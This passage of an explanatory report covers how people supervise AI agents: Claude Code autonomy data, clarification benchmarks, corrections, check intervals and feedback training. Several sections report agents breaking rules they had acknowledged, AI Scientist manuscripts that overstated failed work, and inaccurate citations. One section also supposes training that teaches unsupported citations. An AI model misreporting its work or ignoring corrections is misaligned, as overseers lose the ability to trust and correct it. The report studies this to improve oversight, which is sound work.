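These numbers aren't comparable across companies. OpenAI's leaves out work that nobody gave to an agent, while Anthropic's includes it. If staff delegate half of their work and agents finish half of that alone, the figure would be 50% by OpenAI's method and 25% by Anthropic's. DeepMind's figure depends on what counts as steering. If choosing the task counts, a person steers nearly every change, however capable the agent is.

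### How people supervise Claude Code

The most detailed study of how people supervise agents is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). It covers late 2025 and early 2026, so its figures are probably out of date. It measures turns in Claude Code, which run from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. Roughly the longest one in a thousand lasted over 25 minutes in late September 2025 and over 45 minutes by early January 2026.

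The increase was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out. Anthropic took this as a sign that models could already handle more autonomy than users gave them. Growing trust, more ambitious tasks and improvements to the product could all have contributed. However, the duration of a turn does not measure the quality of the work. The longest turns also became somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the number of users was growing quickly.

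Experienced users gave Claude more freedom but also interrupted it more:

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which Claude acts without asking for approval | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% | About 9% |

Someone who approves every action can stop a bad one by refusing it, so they have less reason to interrupt. Experienced users seem to let the agent work and step in when something looks wrong. But they may also take on harder tasks, and some of the change may just be people adjusting their settings, since Claude Code asked for approval by default.

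Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. This suggests that Claude has some sense of when it is unsure, though Anthropic warns that it may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns by the reason for stopping. The commonest were:

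| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To let the user choose between approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or tell it a technical detail it lacked | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To ask what an unclear request meant | 13% | They could manage alone from there | 7% |
| To ask for passwords or access | 12% | They preferred to do the next step on their own | 7% |
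| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This is better evidence of progress than a fall in interventions alone, which could mean people had stopped paying attention. But Claude judged both how hard the tasks were and whether they succeeded, and the staff may have changed which tasks they gave it.

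### Need and habit

An intervention doesn't prove that the work would have failed without it. In a third of the interruptions in Claude Code, people supplied context or corrections, which is the clearest sign that the agent needed help. People who changed the requirements or took over the next step might have done the same with a skilled colleague. Claude stopped to ask for passwords because of how users had set up its access, which a better model wouldn't change.

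Approvals are even weaker evidence of how much agents need steering. Users approve 97% of the permission requests in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most of the requests are probably for safe, routine commands, but people can also get into the habit of approving them without paying close attention, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue".

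Anthropic has since made auto mode, which lets Claude work for longer without asking, the default on several plans. Approvals will now fall sharply, even if the model and its mistakes stay the same. Anthropic reports that auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested. Among business customers who adopted auto mode, users ship about 25% more code changes. But the most productive users may have switched it on first, so auto mode may not have caused the whole difference.

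A lack of intervention can be just as misleading, because people can correct only the mistakes they notice. In October, OpenAI's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, so a researcher who watched them for eight hours would have about ten minutes for each hour of agent work. Unaided work could therefore have risen partly because researchers had less time to watch each agent, although an uncorrected mistake counts towards the success rate only if the classifier also misses it.

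Confidence is also a poor guide to how carefully people have checked. In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, Eisty (2026) studied accounts collected in 2025 from 527 researchers who had used AI to write code. Over half described running the code, but few mentioned automated tests or review by another person. The researchers' confidence in their own evaluation was unrelated to the checks they reported and most closely related to how much they trusted the tool and themselves. Less experienced programmers trusted the AI more than themselves, while experienced ones trusted themselves more.

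In ordinary work, people step in when they think it is worth the trouble, so usage records can't show what would have happened if they hadn't. Telling the ridership agent that a bus line is missing counts as one intervention, the same as asking for a different colour in a chart. If the planner doesn't notice the missing line, the session has no interventions and may well count as a success.

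## How does human feedback keep an agent close to what the user wants?

People can help an agent by answering questions before the work begins, correcting the agent during it, reviewing the work at checkpoints, or supplying the judgements that developers use in training. Researchers can measure how much this help matters by giving agents the same tasks with and without it. In most of the experiments below, a language model plays the user. This lets researchers repeat a conversation hundreds of times, but a simulated user answers more promptly and consistently than most real users.

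### Why a request leaves things out

A planner who asks an agent why bus ridership fell probably won't say which years to compare, whether school buses count or how certain the answer has to be, because these details seem too obvious to mention or the planner hasn't thought about them. After reading a first draft about the whole city, the planner may realise that the council sets budgets by district and needs an answer for each one. Asking the planner at the start might not have revealed this, because the planner hadn't yet realised it.

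Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, analysed 100 recorded coding sessions and found that 56% of the first requests omitted something that later proved necessary. They judged that agents could have worked out 52% of the useful later additions from the project itself. In their main example, an online shop's checkout keeps timing out, and the owner asks for a module that retries the payment. The logs show that most of these payments went through and only the confirmation failed to arrive, so retrying would charge the customer twice. An owner who doesn't know this can't warn the agent, but the agent can find it in the logs.

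*SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real conversations with coding agents, sorts users into three groups. Expert nitpickers, the most common group, have a stable goal and correct the details. Vague requesters leave decisions to the agent, and mind changers switch goals partway through. An agent can learn much of what a nitpicker wants by asking questions early, but those questions can't reveal a goal that a mind changer hasn't formed yet.

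### Questions before the work begins

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Clar*, based 100 tasks on freelance software jobs that had each paid at least $4,000. The agent received an incomplete request and could question a simulated client for as long as it liked. It then had to build the software without further help, and it succeeded only if the result passed every acceptance test. Two of the models also attempted the tasks without asking anything and with the full requirements in writing:

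| Model | No questions | Questions answered | Full requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Asking questions closed more than half of the gap for both models. The tests may exaggerate this benefit because they expect particular inputs and outputs, so an agent that didn't ask could write a working program and still fail for using a different format. The instructions also told agents to ask about such details, so the experiment shows more about how well they ask than about whether they notice that something is missing.

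GPT-6 Astra, the best of the nine models tested with the option to ask questions, completed only 67% of the tasks. Some failures were ordinary programming errors, since the two models in the table still failed 25% and 29% of the tasks when given the full requirements. Others came from misunderstanding. In a separate test of what the agents had learned, they misstated 3% to 6% of the requirements that the client had fully explained, depending on the model.

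Asking everything at the start also has a limit. In the real conversations behind these jobs, clients disclosed an average of 69% of their later requirements in the first quarter of the conversation. They disclosed the rest afterwards, although the timestamps don't show whether a good question would have drawn them out sooner.

### Do agents notice that something is missing?

To test this, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, removed information from complete tasks, producing 285 incomplete versions. They removed the goal (what to produce), a constraint (such as a budget), an input (such as which file to use) or context (such as who "the team" is). Agents could ask a simulated user, but nothing forced them to. For three of the models, the results on two sets of 100 tasks were:

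| Model | Tool-use tasks: attempts with a question | Success without and with a user | Code repair: attempts with a question | Success without and with a user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 42%, 74% | 81% | 69%, 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 39%, 71% | 11% | 79%, 79% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 44%, 65% | 0% | 73%, 72% |

Success here means at least one of three attempts succeeded. Sonnet 4.5 asked often on one kind of task and rarely on the other, so how often a model asks on one job is weak evidence of how often it will ask on another. The scores don't measure how often missing details matter in ordinary requests, because the researchers deliberately included many tasks that agents had failed without the missing detail. The models are also about a year old.

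Replacing a detail with a vague phrase can do more harm than deleting it. When the researchers replaced a detail with words such as "the file", agents often made a confident wrong guess, whereas deleting the detail could make it easier to notice that something was missing.

An agent that asks often doesn't necessarily ask good questions. A language model that reviewed the conversations judged that GPT-5.2 had asked for unnecessary clarification in 38% of the attempts where it asked anything. The most common fault across the models was packing several questions into one. *AM-Bench* (2026) describes a GPT agent that was missing context for a task about bank transactions and asked which company to look for, where to save the results and in what format. A GLM-5.3 agent with no goal reported only that there was no concrete goal and asked the user to specify one. The first request is more useful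 because the user can answer it in a sentence, without having to work out what the agent needs.

### When an answer comes too late

An answer is worth less once the agent has built on a wrong guess. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured this by supplying the missing information at fixed points in a run, whether or not the agent had asked. They set these points as a share of the length of a typical run with full instructions. The success rates, again for at least one success in three attempts, were:

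| When the information arrived | Tool-use tasks, goal missing | Tool-use tasks, input missing | Code repair, goal missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 57% | 83% |
| 10% of the way | 78% | 46% | 86% |
| 30% | 50% | 36% | 81% |
| 50% | 44% | 36% | 67% |
| 70% | 39% | 32% | 81% |
| 90% | 39% | 25% | 71% |
| Never | 40% | 33% | 46% |

On the tool-use tasks, learning the goal early was almost as good as having it from the start, but learning it 70% of the way through no longer helped. In code repair, even a very late answer was much better than none. These figures don't support the general rule in Gulati and colleagues' summary that any answer after the midpoint leaves an agent worse off than never asking. Each column is based on only 18 to 28 combinations of model and task, so small differences between rows mean little.

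Late answers also waste work, even when the agent recovers. In a third set of tasks, which simulated office work, a fully informed agent would have skipped none of the actions taken before an answer at the 10% point, but 22% of those taken before an answer at the 90% point. In 300 separate sessions, agents could choose when to ask. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

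A planner who wants the agent to explain the fall in ridership for each district should therefore say so before the agent merges its data and chooses its methods. The agent can leave the chart colours until the end.

### Corrections during the work

Correcting an agent gradually conveys requirements less efficiently than giving it a complete request. In *SWE-INTERACT*, Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) gave agents 75 coding tasks in two forms. In one, the agent received full instructions. In the other, a simulated developer began with a brief request, inspected the agent's files and added requirements one at a time, in about seven messages on average. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 51% of the tasks with full instructions and 27% with gradual ones, while GPT-5.5 solved 48% and 25%. The gradual version also cost 2.3 times as much for Opus 4.8 and 3.5 times as much for GPT-5.5.

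About a third of the failure labels were for forgotten requirements, which the developer had mentioned but the agent never carried out, and another third were for technical mistakes. A further 12% were for requirements the simulated developer never mentioned, which is a fault in the experiment, not the agent. With a developer who shared requirements more readily when asked, both models' success rates rose only to 29%, so the developer's reticence explains only a small part of the drop.

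Liu and colleagues studied users who discover what they need by seeing the results. They built 64 software and research tasks with five requirements each. The opening request covered at most two requirements, and none in 39% of the tasks, but the agent could discover all five from the project. After each failed submission, the simulated user described a visible problem, such as a customer charged twice. Kimi K3 completed 22% of the tasks at its first submission and 59% by its fourth, while GPT-5.6 Sol went from 11% to 30%. When given every requirement from the start, Kimi K3 completed 75% and GPT-5.6 Sol completed 64%.

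The eight strongest models fixed 45% of the reported problems in the next submission and another 15% in the one after, leaving 40% unfixed. When the instructions stated the requirements behind that 40% as rules, the same models met 84% of them. Agents often fixed the case the user had complained about but missed the rule behind it, much as the research agents in the previous tests responded to criticism by adding caveats. "Charge each order exactly once" is a better correction than "this customer paid twice", though a user who has seen only one double charge may not know how general the problem is.

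Corrections helped less on the research tasks than on the software tasks. After four submissions, the strongest models reached 87% of their full-information score on software but only 57% on research. Liu and colleagues point out that a missing software requirement usually causes a failure when the agent runs the program. A research project with no control group or too narrow a range of measurements runs without error, so the agent has to find the problem by reading the records.

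In *SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), stronger coding agents generally succeeded more often and needed fewer corrections from a simulated user, who spoke only when the agent's work called for it. The researchers drew the 109 tasks from 11,260 recorded coding sessions, keeping only those with clear goals and results they could check, so this may not hold for open-ended work.

Corrections can also make an agent repeat work if the reviewer can't see what the agent sees. In one run from *PersonaCodeBench* (2026), GPT-6.1 Sol fixed a fault and its tests passed. The simulated user had a different view of the evidence, so the conversation continued, and the agent reran the passing tests twice without changing the code. Showing the user the test results directly might have ended the exchange sooner.

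### Do corrections last?

A person who corrects an agent on Monday would like the correction to hold on Tuesday. Compaction can erase it within a run, but agents also ignore corrections that are still in view. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *TellOnce*, collected 142 cases from one person's coding sessions in which an agent's behaviour conflicted with a correction. They turned some of these into 19 new tasks with 29 checks, such as whether the agent deleted its temporary files. Averaged over six models, agents complied with:

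| What the agent had from earlier corrections | Checks passed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 31.6% |
| Past corrections retrieved by a memory tool | 42.5% |
| Only the rules relevant to the task | 54.0% |
| All the rules | 55.0% |
| Relevant rules, with explicit checks on the agent's work | 70.1% |

Selecting the relevant rules made no real difference, which suggests that having too many rules was not the only problem. Some agents acknowledged a rule or repeated it in their plan, then broke it. Checks helped because they compared what the agent had done with the rule and prompted a revision if the agent had broken it.

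Zhou and colleagues then built a system that turns corrections into such rules automatically. On one set of tasks with simulated users, GPT-5.6 Sol violated a preference in 56% of its answers with the rules as text and in 39% with the checks, while its task score hardly changed. A rule about removing temporary files is easy to check, but "consider the less obvious explanations" would need a second language model to judge whether the agent followed it, and some rules have no reliable check at all.

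### How often should someone check?

Frequent checks take up a person's time, but rare ones let the agent work for longer in the wrong direction. Suppose that wrong turns come at random at a rate of w per hour, that a check takes c hours, and that someone checks every T hours. If every check catches any wrong turn, the agent has been off track for T/2 hours on average by the time someone notices. The loss per hour of work is then

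c/T + wT/2

where the first term is the time spent checking and the second is the work the agent has to redo. The sum is smallest when T = √(2c/w). For one wrong turn in 20 hours and a 15-minute check, that is √(0.5/0.05), or about 3.2 hours.

At that interval, checks and wasted work together take up about 9 minutes per hour. Checking every hour would raise the total to about 17 minutes, and checking every eight hours would raise it to about 14, so getting the interval roughly right is good enough.

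If a check catches only half of the wrong turns, each one lasts an extra interval on average, and the second term becomes 3wT/2. The best interval then falls to about 1.8 hours, and the loss rises to about 16 minutes per hour. A less reliable reviewer should therefore check more often, provided that each check has a fresh chance of finding the mistake. A planner who doesn't know that a bus line exists won't notice that it is missing from the data, however often they check.

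The calculation is only an illustration. It assumes that wrong turns are equally likely throughout the run, that all the work between a wrong turn and its discovery is useless, and that a check takes the same time no matter how much work the agent has done. It also counts an hour of the agent's work as equal to an hour of the reviewer's. If the reviewer's hour is worth ten of the agent's, c is effectively 2.5 hours and the best interval is 10 hours.

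In real runs, a fixed schedule of checks needs some exceptions. Misunderstandings about the goal are often present from the start, so an early check of the agent's plan is more useful than a later check of the same length. A person should also check just before any step the agent can't undo, such as deleting data or sending the ridership report to the council.

### Training on people's judgements

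The help described so far applies to one user or one run. Developers can also collect people's judgements and train a model on them, which changes its behaviour for everyone who uses it. In a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's responses, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer.

Training of this kind can discourage questions. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) point out in *CollabLLM* that it usually rewards each reply on its own. Judged that way, a direct answer looks more helpful than a question, even if the answer rests on a wrong guess that the user must then spend time correcting.

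Their method rewards a reply for what happens later in the conversation. For each possible reply, a language model playing the user simulates how the conversation might continue. The reward is the average value of

success at the task + rating of the interaction − penalty for length

over these conversations, which the researchers extended by up to three further exchanges. In an invented example, an immediate draft leads to a result worth 0.5 on average, while a question about the intended readers leads to one worth 0.8. The question then earns the higher reward, although it adds nothing to the document.

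Wu and colleagues trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. In simulated conversations, one version solved 16.5% of a set of hard math problems, while the original solved 11%, or 12.5% when instructed to ask questions. They also had 201 people write documents with an AI assistant. Those who used the trained model were 17.6% more satisfied and spent 10.4% less time.

The study is good evidence that training can make a model work better with a user in a short conversation. It doesn't show how much the method would help an agent that works alone for hours, where the consequences of a question may appear a thousand steps later. A model also can't learn from training what a particular planner wants, only habits that help with many users, such as asking or reading the logs first.

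### When the reviewer is the weak point

People can judge work only by what they see, and polished work may be wrong. Rasheed and colleagues cite an independent evaluation of The AI Scientist in which 5 of 12 experiments failed to run because of coding errors. The system still produced finished manuscripts and presented a standard training technique as a new discovery. They also cite an audit of several research agents in which only 40% to 80% of the citations were accurate. If developers train a model on the approval of readers who like well-cited reports but don't open the sources, the model could learn to add citations whether or not they support the text. Both evaluations found work that looked better than it was, but neither showed that training on approval had made this problem worse.

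Rasheed and colleagues argue that the main work in checking a long report is tracing each claim to its evidence, rather than reading. They propose measuring how many claims link to specific evidence, whether that evidence supports them, whether the report shows contradictory findings, and how much effort a check takes. In the ridership report, linking each percentage to the rows of data behind it would let a planner who knows the city notice that a bus line is missing. The proposal still needs a trial with real reviewers.

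Shorter summaries can help if they give the reviewer something specific to check. In one PersonaCodeBench session, the simulated user asked for a single failing case and its correct result before the agent wrote any code. In its final explanation, the agent linked that case to the relevant lines. A person could check this example in a minute or two, though a simulated user can't show whether people would understand the code better. A summary also includes only what the agent noticed, so it would probably not mention the missing bus line either.

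Reviewers who have to check too often may stop looking carefully, and the high approval rate in Claude Code may be an example. In the first example of the interval calculation, if the reviewer checks every 1.6 hours instead of every 3.2, but tires and catches only half of the wrong turns instead of all of them, the loss rises from about 9 minutes per hour to about 17.

A careful reviewer can still give bad instructions. *SWE-Touch* (2026) inserted incorrect edits, presented as the user's, into code that an agent was working on. In 63.3% of the failed runs, the faulty code was still there at the end. Similarly, in 10 of 100 failed runs that Liu and colleagues examined, the agent acted on the owner's mistaken belief even though the project's records contradicted it.

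An agent that overruled its user whenever the data contradicted them would cause the opposite problem. The planner may know that last year's passenger counters were faulty, while the counts look normal to the agent. It is safer for the agent to point out the conflict and let the planner decide, though this means one more interruption.

An agent can interrupt the user less by asking only about decisions that have serious consequences or are hard to reverse. If it has a 10% chance of guessing wrong about which districts to include, and a wrong guess would waste ten hours, guessing wastes an hour on average, so a five-minute question is clearly worth asking. The colour of a chart doesn't justify an interruption, even if the agent has no idea which colour the planner prefers.

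Pu and colleagues tested a version of this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the tool-use tasks. When they told the agent the user was sitting beside it waiting to answer, it asked 266 questions over 300 attempts. When they told it the user was a busy executive whom it should interrupt only to prevent a factual failure, it asked 124. The answers raised the average share of each task completed by 26 percentage points with the waiting user and by 17 with the busy one. The agent therefore kept about two thirds of the benefit with fewer than half the questions.
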